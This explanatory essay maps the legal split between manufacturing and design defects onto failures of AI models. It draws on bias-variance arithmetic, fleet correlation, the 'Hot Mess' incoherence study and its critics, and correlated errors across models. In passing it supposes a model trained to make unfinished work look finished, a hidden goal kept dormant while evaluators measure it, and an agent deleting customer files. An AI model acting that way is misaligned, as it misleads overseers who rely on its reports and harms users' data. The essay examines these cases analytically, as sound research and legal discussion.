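# Manufacturing and design defects as categories for random and shared AI failures

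## Product defects and how an AI model is made

Product liability law governs when a company must pay for harm its products cause. American courts recognize three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect occurs when a product departs from its intended design, such as when one bottle has a weak spot in its glass. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit built to that design shares it. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction or caution. The kind of defect largely determines what an injured person has to prove.

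Artificial intelligence models fit this scheme awkwardly. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, and nobody writes most of its behaviour by hand. They then run many identical copies. Some failures appear in one conversation but not the next, while others are latent in every copy. The legal categories developed around products such as bottles, trucks and power tools, and two accidents in California show their original purpose.

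### Two accidents in California

In October 1966 William Cronin was driving a bakery's delivery truck when a pickup collided with it and forced it into a ditch. The hasp, a hinged aluminium fastener that held the loaded bread trays behind his seat, broke, and the trays shot forward and threw him through the windshield. His expert testified that the metal was full of holes and cracks too small for the naked eye, and that a sound hasp would have held. A jury awarded him $45,000 against the J.B.E. Olson Corporation, the sales agent for the assembled truck. The California Supreme Court upheld the award in *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp*, in an opinion by Sullivan (1972).

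Cronin claimed that this particular hasp was made of bad metal, not that using a hasp was a mistake. Olson objected that nobody could call the hasp defective without some industry standard. The court disagreed, because Olson knew that the hasp was there to hold the trays and that the truck would travel on public highways, where collisions are foreseeable. The jury could therefore judge the hasp by whether it served its purpose.

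Ray Barker's accident, in August 1970, was of a different kind. Barker was operating a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift, on a building site at the University of California at Santa Cruz. He was filling in for the regular operator, who had called in sick and later testified that he was afraid of the lifts planned for that day. The ground sloped in several directions. As Barker raised a load of lumber toward the second storey, it seemed to tip. His workmates shouted to him to jump, and a falling piece of lumber struck him as he scrambled away.

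Nothing on Barker's loader had broken. His experts criticized its design because it had a narrow base and lacked outriggers (arms that swing out to steady a machine), a roll bar, seat belts, an automatic lock on the lever that levelled the load, and a "park" position. The defence experts replied that the loader was stable on the terrain it was built for, that seat belts would trap an operator who needed to get out fast, and that no competing loader of similar lifting height came with outriggers. The jury found for the defendants by ten votes to two. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978), the California Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong definition of a defect. The court did not decide whether the loader was defective.

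Tobriner used the case to explain why the two kinds of claim need different proof. A jury can identify a porous hasp by comparing it with a sound one. But a badly designed loader matches the manufacturer's plans and every other loader of its line, so comparison doesn't reveal the defect and the jury needs another standard.

### The Restatement and the states

Most American product liability law is state law, much of it made by judges case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and law professors, publishes Restatements, which organise the rules it draws from those cases. A Restatement becomes binding only when a court or legislature adopts it, as many do. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, from 1965, made sellers liable for products "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user". Sullivan observed in Cronin's case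 that the section matched the law of only a few states when it appeared, but that a substantial majority soon followed it.

Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) gives the standard wording for the three kinds of defect. CALI's open casebook, *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, reprints it. A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design", even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving that alternative out makes the product "not reasonably safe". It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided those risks, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe. *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from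 Negligence* (Rothstein and Coleman, 2022) repeats one of the Restatement's illustrations, in which the label on a tile adhesive told users to put out all sources of fire. A buyer opened the windows but left the stove's pilot light burning, and the fumes caught fire. The jury decides whether the label should have mentioned pilot lights.

States agree about manufacturing defects but disagree about design defects. According to the teaching materials in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, every American jurisdiction now accepts strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for manufacturing defects. States do not agree on the Restatement (Third) of Torts as a whole. The Pennsylvania courts declined to adopt it in *Tincher v. Omega Flex*, though they took some of its principles into account. Earlier, in California's *Cronin* case, Justice Sullivan refused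 to make injured people prove that a defect was "unreasonably dangerous" as well as that it existed.

A Texas case in the CALI casebook shows that classifying a defect as manufacturing or design can change what a plaintiff must prove. Tiburicio Ledesma said the rear axle of his nearly new Ford pickup came loose before the truck crashed. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded him $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not asked the jurors whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications or planned output. Without that question, the court reasoned, the jurors might have found a manufacturing defect when they were really faulting Ford's design, and a design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative.

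### Why the two kinds of defect bring different rules

In the nineteenth century an injured person could usually sue only whoever had sold him the product. The New York judge Benjamin Cardozo largely ended that rule in 1916, in a case about a collapsing car wheel, but the victim still had to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. In 1944 a waitress injured by a Coca-Cola bottle that broke in her hand won her case in the California Supreme Court on ordinary negligence grounds. Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately to argue that negligence should not matter, because the manufacturer can anticipate hazards that the public cannot, insure against the injuries that remain, and spread the cost over all its customers. The whole court adopted his view in 1963, in the case of a man hit by a piece of wood that flew out of a home workshop tool.

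Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, gives the Restatement drafters' reasons for keeping manufacturing defects under strict liability. Many such defects result from carelessness, but the victim can seldom prove it because the evidence is inside the factory. A manufacturer also chooses how much to spend on quality control, knowing that a predictable number of flawed units will get through, even if it cannot tell which. Strict liability makes the manufacturer bear the cost of that decision. It is less certain how often the rule changes the result. William Prosser, who drafted section 402A, once guessed that fewer than one case in a hundred would allow recovery under strict liability but not under negligence.

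Design defects are harder to judge because the plaintiff is challenging the maker's own plans, so those plans cannot serve as the standard. Every lawnmower carries some danger, and a bigger guard may make it heavier, more expensive and harder to use. A verdict against a design also implies that the whole product line is defective. In a 1984 case about a loading-dock ramp, which Steenson discusses, the Minnesota Supreme Court reasoned that a jury can judge a manufacturing flaw by comparing the product with a flawless one, but must judge a design by weighing the same factors the manufacturer weighed when it consciously chose that design. This reasoning assumes that somebody chose the design, which was a fairly safe assumption for ramps.

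Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The test comes from the official comments to section 402A, under which good whiskey is not defective just because it makes people drunk, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil, a toxic by-product of distilling, is defective.

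Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, given the safer designs that were available. Tobriner's factors include the gravity and likelihood of the harm, and the feasibility, cost, and drawbacks of a safer design for the product or its users. The Barker court accepted either test and treated consumer expectations as a minimum, so a design that met them could still be defective. States differ on who must prove that a safer design was available.

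The resemblance to negligence is plain. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke from its moorings, Judge Learned Hand expressed carelessness as an inequality. If P is the probability of an accident, L the loss it would cause and B the burden of preventing it, a person who omits the precaution is careless when

B < P × L.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million loss justifies any precaution that costs less than $1,000. If B is the price of a safer design, the formula comes close to the risk-utility test. Steenson concludes that negligence and strict liability are nearly the same in Minnesota design cases, since the jury hears the same instruction under either. Rothstein and Coleman disagree, and develop five standards that keep the balancing but are still stricter than negligence. Tobriner distinguished the two theories in 1978 on the ground that, under strict liability, the jury judges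 the product with hindsight and may find it defective even though its designers behaved reasonably. That difference is real but smaller than the one between either design test and the rule for a manufacturing defect such as a porous hasp, which involves no balancing.

The line between manufacturing and design defects was never perfectly clean. Sullivan, in Cronin's case, called the distinction untenable and gave the example of a part that fails at a weld. The welder may have done poor work, or a designer may have saved money by specifying a metal that is hard to weld. If the legal standards differed, lawyers would fight over the label. Courts drew the distinction anyway, and they can usually apply it to mechanical products because the design is set down in a drawing and the product is made separately in a workshop.

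### How developers make a model

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes a model as a mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs, and notes that the common law of torts, the judge-made law of civil wrongs, applies to a new technology before any legislature acts. Whether a model counts as a "product" is disputed. If it does, separating design defects from manufacturing defects requires deciding which parts of making a model are its design and which are its manufacture.

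Before training, engineers choose an architecture, which fixes what calculations the model will perform and how many adjustable numbers, or weights, it will have. They also choose the training text and the training schedule. These choices resemble a blueprint, except that engineers don't specify the value of any weight the way a blueprint specifies the dimensions of a finished part. The weights begin as random numbers, and training then adjusts them.

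Pretraining gives the weights useful values. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability p, its penalty is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. A training program then nudges every weight in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) pretrained six open models on web pages, computer code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages, including some ten trillion tokens of synthetic text. The result of pretraining is a base model, which can continue a text but is generally not yet fit for practical tasks, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

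Further training, called post-training, makes the model fit for use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports using examples of mathematics, coding, conversation, role-play and safety, among others, and getting the best results from about one and a half passes through them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights. Late in developing their largest model, the K2-Horizon developers found in testing that it handled some unfamiliar formats for agent tasks badly, so they added a final round of examples to correct this.

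A training run resembles both production and design. Like a factory, it carries out a plan by machine with some chance variation, since a second run from different random starting weights would end with different numbers. But developers perform the full run once, and every copy they sell descends from it, so the run also resembles making a prototype that engineers then freeze as the design. The K2-Horizon repair also fits both categories. A single change to the weights mended the faulty unit, as a factory inspector would, and revised the design, as an engineer would after finding a fault in a prototype.

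Some developers also write down how they want the model to behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, set out Anthropic's intentions for the values and conduct of its Claude models. This is the nearest thing in the whole process to a specification, but no computer executes it line by line. It has to pass through training. In one method, which Fortune (2026) describes, the model criticises and revises its own answers in the light of the written principles. The researchers behind *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used a longer route for their own constitution:

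1. They fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents that described the constitution's rules in various settings.
2. They had a model answer questions to which one of the rules applied, with the constitution in front of it. They kept the answers and reasoning that were consistent with the rules, and trained on them with the constitution taken away.
3. They ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which a judge model checked answers against the constitution and set the reward.

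Errors can occur at each step. A synthetic document may misdescribe a rule, a filter may pass a bad answer, and a judge may reward an answer that only looks compliant.

OpenAI concedes in its *Model Spec* (2025), a similar document, that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as partly descriptive and partly a target to train toward. When OpenAI measured compliance, the later models of its GPT-5 generation scored in the mid-to-high 80s. If a loader company published its drawings and reported such a score for its loaders, it would be reporting many manufacturing defects. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the *Model Spec* is a goal rather than a design drawing, and that the intended design is the model the company tested and chose to release. Whether the law should treat the *Model Spec* or the released model as the intended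 design is an open question.

A system prompt is text that the developer, or a business using the model, places ahead of the user's conversation. It may set a tone or forbid a topic, and the Nemotron-Cascade 2 developers use it to list the tools the model may call. It is the part of the finished system most like a blueprint, because someone writes it in ordinary language and can edit it quickly without changing the weights. It is easy to confuse with a constitution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long account of its own values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that the text had been part of training.

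Copying the weights is the step that most resembles a production line, but it is more reliable than bottling. The weights are a file, and a computer can duplicate a file exactly and check the copy bit by bit. Every deployed copy of a model therefore normally has the same weights, so there is no obvious counterpart to the flaw in Cronin's hasp, which affected one unit but not the next.

Variation returns when the model runs. For each next token the model computes a score z, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

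p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and T, the "temperature", is a setting somebody chooses. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the less likely token comes up about 12 per cent of the time, and at 0.5 about 2 per cent. One unlucky draw early in an answer can send the rest of it somewhere else, so two copies with identical weights may answer the same question differently, and so may one copy asked twice. A bad draw looks like the odd bottle that bursts. Yet the engineers put the dice there on purpose and set the temperature, as a designer does. Whether the thing to compare is the output or the model that produced it remains unsettled.

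Random draws cannot explain every failure. A developer might state in writing that its model should be candid about unfinished work, but then train it by reinforcement learning with a grader that gives high marks to reports that sound successful. The model could come out trying to make its work look finished whether or not it is. This is a misaligned goal, meaning one that differs from the goal its developer meant it to have. If the developer copied the weights perfectly, every copy would have the same goal, just as the loaders in Barker's case all matched. But nobody designed or wanted this trait, just as nobody wanted the holes in Cronin's hasp, and it contradicts the developer's written statement, which is the closest thing to a specification. It is therefore unclear whether the trait is a design defect, because every copy has it, or a manufacturing defect, because it departs from what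 the developer intended.

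## Random and shared failure in numbers

A developer can't tell from one bad answer whether an unlucky draw or a misaligned goal produced it, but can find out by asking the model the same question many times. The answers will vary if the failure is random, and the same mistake will keep recurring if it is shared.

Statisticians call the two parts variance and bias. Let t be the right answer and y the model's answer, which may change from one attempt to the next. The bias is the difference between the average answer and t. The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. Together they make up the average squared error:

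error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a steady model always answers 2 too high, and an erratic model misses by +2 or −2 with equal probability. Both have a mean squared error of 4, but the steady model's error is all bias, while the erratic model's is all variance because its misses average out to zero. If we average 16 answers from each model, the erratic model's independent errors partly cancel, which divides the variance by 16 and reduces its mean squared error to 0.25. The steady model's stays at 4 because all 16 answers contain the same mistake. Asking again therefore reduces random error but not bias, and 16 matching answers may make a biased answer look well confirmed.

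### A fleet of 10,000 agents

A company that runs many copies of a model also cares how many of them fail on the same day. Suppose 10,000 agents each do one task a day, and each fails with probability 0.001. The company should expect 10 failures a day on average, however one agent's failure relates to another's. The spread around 10 depends heavily on that relation. Let N be the number of agents, p the chance that one of them fails, and ρ the correlation between any two agents' failures, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the agents always fail together. The variance of the daily count is

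Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0, the variance is 9.99 and the standard deviation is about 3. With ρ = 1, the standard deviation is about 316. A correlation of 0.01 would be too weak to notice when comparing two agents, yet it multiplies the variance by about 101 from its value at ρ = 0 and raises the standard deviation to about 32.

Copies of a model draw their random tokens separately, so any correlation between their failures must come from the weights and circumstances they share. For example, a changed web page could confuse every agent on the same morning. The table shows four ways to average 10 failures a day.

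| How the failures arise | ρ | Standard deviation | Days with no failure | A bad day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent fails independently | 0 | 3 | 1 in 22,000 | about 20 failures, once a year |
| On one day in 11 a shared trigger gives every agent a 1.1% chance of failing; on other days none fails | 0.01 | 32 | 10 in 11 | about 110 failures |
| On one day in 100,000 every agent fails; on other days they fail independently | 0.01 | 32 | 1 in 20,000 | 10,000 failures |
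| All agents fail together or none does | 1 | 316 | 999 in 1,000 | 10,000 failures |

The two middle rows have the same average, correlation and standard deviation. In one, the company has a bad day every week or two, while in the other it would see nothing unusual for about 270 years, on average, and then lose the whole fleet at once.

Justice Traynor's insurance argument for strict liability suits independent failures well, because next year's total is easy to forecast. An insurer covering the failures in the bottom row would collect premiums for years and then receive 10,000 claims in a day.

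### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the bias-variance formula to language models. They wanted to know whether highly capable models will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being, in their phrase, a "hot mess" that pursues nothing consistently. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

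error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error,

with both totals taken over a set of questions. At 0 the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its mistakes have no consistent direction. Because the measure is a ratio, a model can make fewer mistakes than another and still score as more incoherent. Textbook uses of the formula retrain a model many times to see how the results vary. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied the random draws and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt, so their variance is the kind a customer meets when asking twice.

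They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all models of 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken. The tasks were

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge)
- SWE-bench, where an agent repairs faults in real software and unit tests, small automatic checks, judge the repair
- questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected
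- an artificial task in which small models, trained from scratch, learned to imitate a program that descends step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function.

They collected at least 30 samples per question from the existing models. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each. They scored the multiple-choice answers with a version of the formula designed for probabilities, and SWE-bench with ordinary squared error.

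If a passed SWE-bench unit test is scored as 1 and a failed one as 0, the target is always 1. When an agent's code passes a test in 27 of 30 runs, the average error is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01, and the variance is 0.09, so variance makes up nine-tenths of the error. If the code never passes, all of the error is bias. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, therefore equals the pass rate on any single test.

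The same arithmetic ties error-incoherence to the fleet. Let θ be the chance that a copy fails in a given situation, and let p be the average of θ over all situations. On pass-or-fail tasks, error-incoherence I is 1 − (average of θ²)/p. If all the copies face the same situation on the same day, the correlation between two of them is (average of θ² − p²)/[p(1 − p)]. Combining these gives

ρ = 1 − I/(1 − p).

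For rare failures, ρ is close to 1 − I. If 90 per cent of a model's error were variance, ρ would be about 0.1, and the standard deviation in the fleet of 10,000 would be about 100, some thirty times the figure for independent failures. The correlation would be lower if the agents did unrelated tasks. Still, a failure that looks mostly random to one user can look strongly shared to the company running the fleet.

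The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found this rise on multiple choice, software repair and the artificial task. Answers to open-ended safety questions, which have no right answer to measure bias against, also varied more when the reasoning was longer. In one example, picked because it was among the most variable, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt.

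Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, which might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

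Model size had mixed effects. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though that trend was noisy. The Gemma3 family behaved similarly on MMLU, but Llama3 did not. On the artificial task, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew, so they learned where the program was heading before they could follow it reliably.

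The last experiment repeated the averaging of 16 answers on a real model. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias did not change, as the formula predicts. They noted that an agent acting in the world often cannot use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a database cannot be averaged.

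Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", and the plant melts down. They exclude from this prediction goals that developers train in by mistake. Those goals would add to bias, which they divide by source, and they think the resulting errors may come to dominate as models improve.

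They also note that the method needs a well-defined target, such as a correct option or a passing test, so it reveals little about open-ended or hidden goals. They did not test why incoherence grows with length.

### Objections and replies

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) soon objected that incoherence, as a ratio, does not measure danger. A model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand would count as extremely incoherent even though it rarely went wrong, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought the abstract overstated the results on model size, since most of the comparisons showed incoherence flat or falling as models grew.

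In the discussion below the post, a co-author of the paper agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more exact name and that parts of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. In another reply, the research team apologised for a hasty blog post, which they revised, but defended the paper. They said that the link with task length is robust and that a model with high variance and low bias is safer, because any untrained goal it pursued would differ between copies.

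The disagreement most relevant to shared failure is about deception. RobertM, in an exchange with the commenter David Johnston, wrote that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. The co-author who defended the paper argued that such a model would show up as bias, because it would reliably produce an outcome its developer did not want. Both can be right, since they have different periods in mind. Bias on a test set measures only the model's behavior on that test set, so a goal that stays dormant there adds nothing to it. The experiments are therefore good evidence about mistakes on long tasks but very little evidence about hidden goals. Johnston, who defended the approach, suggested that a fair account would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that confusion will outweigh scheming in far stronger systems.

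*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts, because a short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support any of them. The scatter in answers would then come from the questions, whichever model answered. This explanation fits multiple choice better than software repair, where the agent has no list of options. A commenter on RobertM's post thought the whole result was obvious because harder tasks produce more mistakes. On a pass-or-fail test, however, a lower pass rate means that variance makes up a smaller share of the error. The rise in that share on SWE-bench therefore doesn't simply follow from there being more mistakes. On longer tasks, a larger share of the failures fell on tests that the same model passed in other runs.

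*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that the measure groups together an agent that loses track of its early instructions, one that never looks for information it needs, and one whose values are wrong. It proposes repeating the failed runs with the key instruction restated just before the decision, and predicts that most of the failures would disappear. Nobody in the discussion reported trying this.

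### Different models, the same mistakes

If copies of one model share its biases, a model from another company can help check its work, but only to the extent that the two make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture. Some of this agreement may not be shared error, because accurate models will also agree where the answer key is wrong.

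Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none.

Newer tests had similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. On a benchmark of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's score of 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4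 per cent of the questions.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In the fact-checking experiments of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two models with the most similar errors came from different families, Gemma and Qwen. Retraining does not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges trained from one base model with different random seeds made more similar errors than the average pair of different models.

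Pairwise correlations can still understate how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2 per cent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3 per cent. Seventeen is a small count, and Chen gives a range of 3 to 8 per cent for the true rate. Chen also proves that groups of models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often they all fail together, as the middle rows of the fleet table show.

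In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They kept 48 programs that passed a 200-case screen and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

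Many of the shared faults came from hard or ambiguous parts of the written specification, which led different agents to make the same mistake. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. This doesn't contradict the Colombian result, because Ron and colleagues compared their groups with the average program, while the Colombian test compared its vote with the best model.

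### Random and systematic failure in engineering

Safety engineers have long made a similar distinction between random and systematic failures. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains it using IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation and happens at an unpredictable time, though engineers can estimate the rate across many parts. Systematic failures, which include software faults, have a definite cause and recur whenever the triggering condition returns, until someone removes the cause.

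Whether a backup is useful depends on whether failures are random or shared. If a sensor fails once in 1,000 demands, two independent sensors will both fail about once in a million. A programming error copied into both sensors removes that gain, because the same trigger disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

By this standard a model's failures are mostly systematic, since weights do not wear out. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns against applying hardware methods to software, and especially to machine learning, because measuring a breakdown rate does not reveal the design problem behind a systematic fault. Engineers still use rates. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system that relies on a neural network to recognise images. The network always gives the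 same response to the same image, but the analysis treats its misses as random because the images arrive at random.

Lundteigen and Rausand allow this reasoning when the trigger occurs at random, but it becomes risky when triggers cluster. Suppose a detector misses one image in ten and the brakes fail only after three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the brakes fail one time in 1,000. If the misses always occur together, for example because glare from a low sun causes all three, the brakes fail one time in ten.

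Sampling also adds real chance, and the closest parallel in engineering may be human error. The *Random Failure* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, reprints a definition that includes lapses from inattention, stress or tiredness. The AI distracted by French poetry would fit that definition.

### Frequency and legal category

Manufacturing defects can cause shared failures as well as random ones, so random and shared failure don't correspond exactly to manufacturing and design defects, even though Cronin's hasp was one bad part and Barker's loader was like every other. According to Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, the cause of a systematic failure can only be removed by a change of "the design or of the manufacturing process", or of procedures, documentation and the like.

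If the foundry had cast a month's hasps from the same porous metal, every truck fitted with one would have been dangerous in the same way, and the correlation between their failures would have been close to 1. Each hasp would still have had a manufacturing defect, because it departed from the intended design. If a designer specifies a cheap sensor for a smoke alarm, knowing that it will miss one fire in 1,000, and the factory builds every alarm exactly to the drawing, the failures will scatter at random among the buyers. But a buyer whose alarm stayed silent would have to claim a design defect.

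The legal categories depend on whether a product is compared with its own intended design or with an outside standard, not on how often it fails. An agent that deletes a customer's files in one run out of 1,000 may be working just as its engineers built it, with a temperature setting they knew would sometimes produce odd choices. An agent that hides unfinished work in all 10,000 copies may be departing from everything its developer wrote down. A court can learn from repeated runs how often each failure will happen and how many customers it will reach at once, but not what the developer intended.

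## Failures in one copy, one session or one training run

Under California's jury instruction *CACI No. 1202. Strict Liability* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), a product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its maker's design or specifications, or from "other typical units" of its line. The unit is obvious when the product is a bottle, but for an AI model it could be at least four things: a copy of the weights, a session in which a customer uses that copy, a single output, or the training run that produced every copy. The choice can decide a case, because an answer that deletes a customer's files is atypical as an output, but the copy that produced it may be identical to every other copy.

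### The argument from perfect copies

Turner and Richardson (1999), in *Software Defect Classes and No-fault Liability*, argue that a coding slip can be a manufacturing defect even though it appears in every copy of the software. They disagree with the common view that software cannot have manufacturing defects because computers copy it perfectly, and they quote a lawyer who concluded that only the physical disk or tape could have one. In their example, the designer of a radiation machine specifies that the beam must shut off above a certain dose, but a programmer types the wrong comparison sign. An inspector would find the mistake by checking the code against the maker's own plan. Nobody chose the mistake, and weighing risks more carefully at the design stage would not have prevented it. It stays hidden until someone gets hurt, and the patient can do nothing about it. In their view, these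 are the marks of a manufacturing defect, and they call the slip a "generic manufacturing defect". Henderson, a legal scholar, had called a similar flaw an "inadvertent design defect" in 1973.

Perfect copying therefore shows only that the copying step adds no new flaws. It also means that half of the California definition no longer helps, because a faulty copy does not differ from the other copies when they all have the fault. The jury can then only compare the product with its specification, and Turner and Richardson doubt that this is enough. Software specifications are often incomplete or ambiguous, and programmers make design decisions as they write the code. Unlike workers on a car assembly line, they have nearly as much freedom as the designer. Arthur Reyes, a fellow student, pointed out to Turner that a company could also escape strict liability by writing a specification so vague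 that almost any product would satisfy it.

They conclude that no reliable method separates the two kinds of defect in code. They still reject the easy remedy of judging all software by negligence, because a manufacturer could then avoid strict liability by moving safety functions from hardware into software. Reyes's point applies to AI with little change. Unlike a developer that publishes nothing, one that publishes detailed rules for its model's conduct gives injured people a standard to measure it by.

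### Copies of the weights, and the chips that run them

A damaged copy of the weights is the easiest case. If a storage fault alters the file in one data centre, that copy differs from the developer's master file and from the other copies, much as Cronin's porous hasp differed from a sound one. Engineers can detect the damage by comparing the copy with the master.

A sound copy can still run on a faulty chip. A processor or memory cell can return a wrong value without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The effect depends on which bit is wrong. One common format for model calculations, bf16, stores a number in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. If the last digit bit flips in a weight of 0.5, the weight becomes about 0.504, and nobody would notice. If the top exponent bit flips, it becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and any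 calculation that uses it produces nonsense. Large errors tend to be obvious, while small ones could make one machine's answers slightly worse for weeks.

Legal fault depends on why the bit flipped. A chip that left the factory with a bad circuit has a manufacturing defect because it departs from the chipmaker's design. If a stray particle disturbs a sound chip, no maker has departed from any plan, and the injured person would have to argue that the design was defective because the system should have detected the error or survived it. The plaintiff's experts made this argument in a lawsuit over a Toyota Camry that, according to its driver, had accelerated on its own. The opinion in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration* (Selna, 2013) lists bit flips in memory among the events that could halt tasks in the car's software, and notes that most of the tasks could stop without the monitoring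 chip detecting it. The experts thus used a chance event in one car as evidence about the design of every Camry with the same software.

### Sessions that went wrong

Besides the model's weights, a customer's session depends on a system prompt, sampling settings, the software that runs the model and the route a request takes through the company's servers. Any of these can go wrong while the weights stay intact.

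*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is Anthropic's account of three bugs that made its Claude models worse for some users in August and early September 2025. From August 5, a routing bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a coming version that could read longer texts. It affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29 engineers changed how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose to a peak of 16 per cent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service the peak was 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it was below 0.0004 per cent. The routing was "sticky", meaning that a user whose first message reached the wrong server would probably stay there, so the failures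 looked scattered across the customer base but clustered within single conversations.

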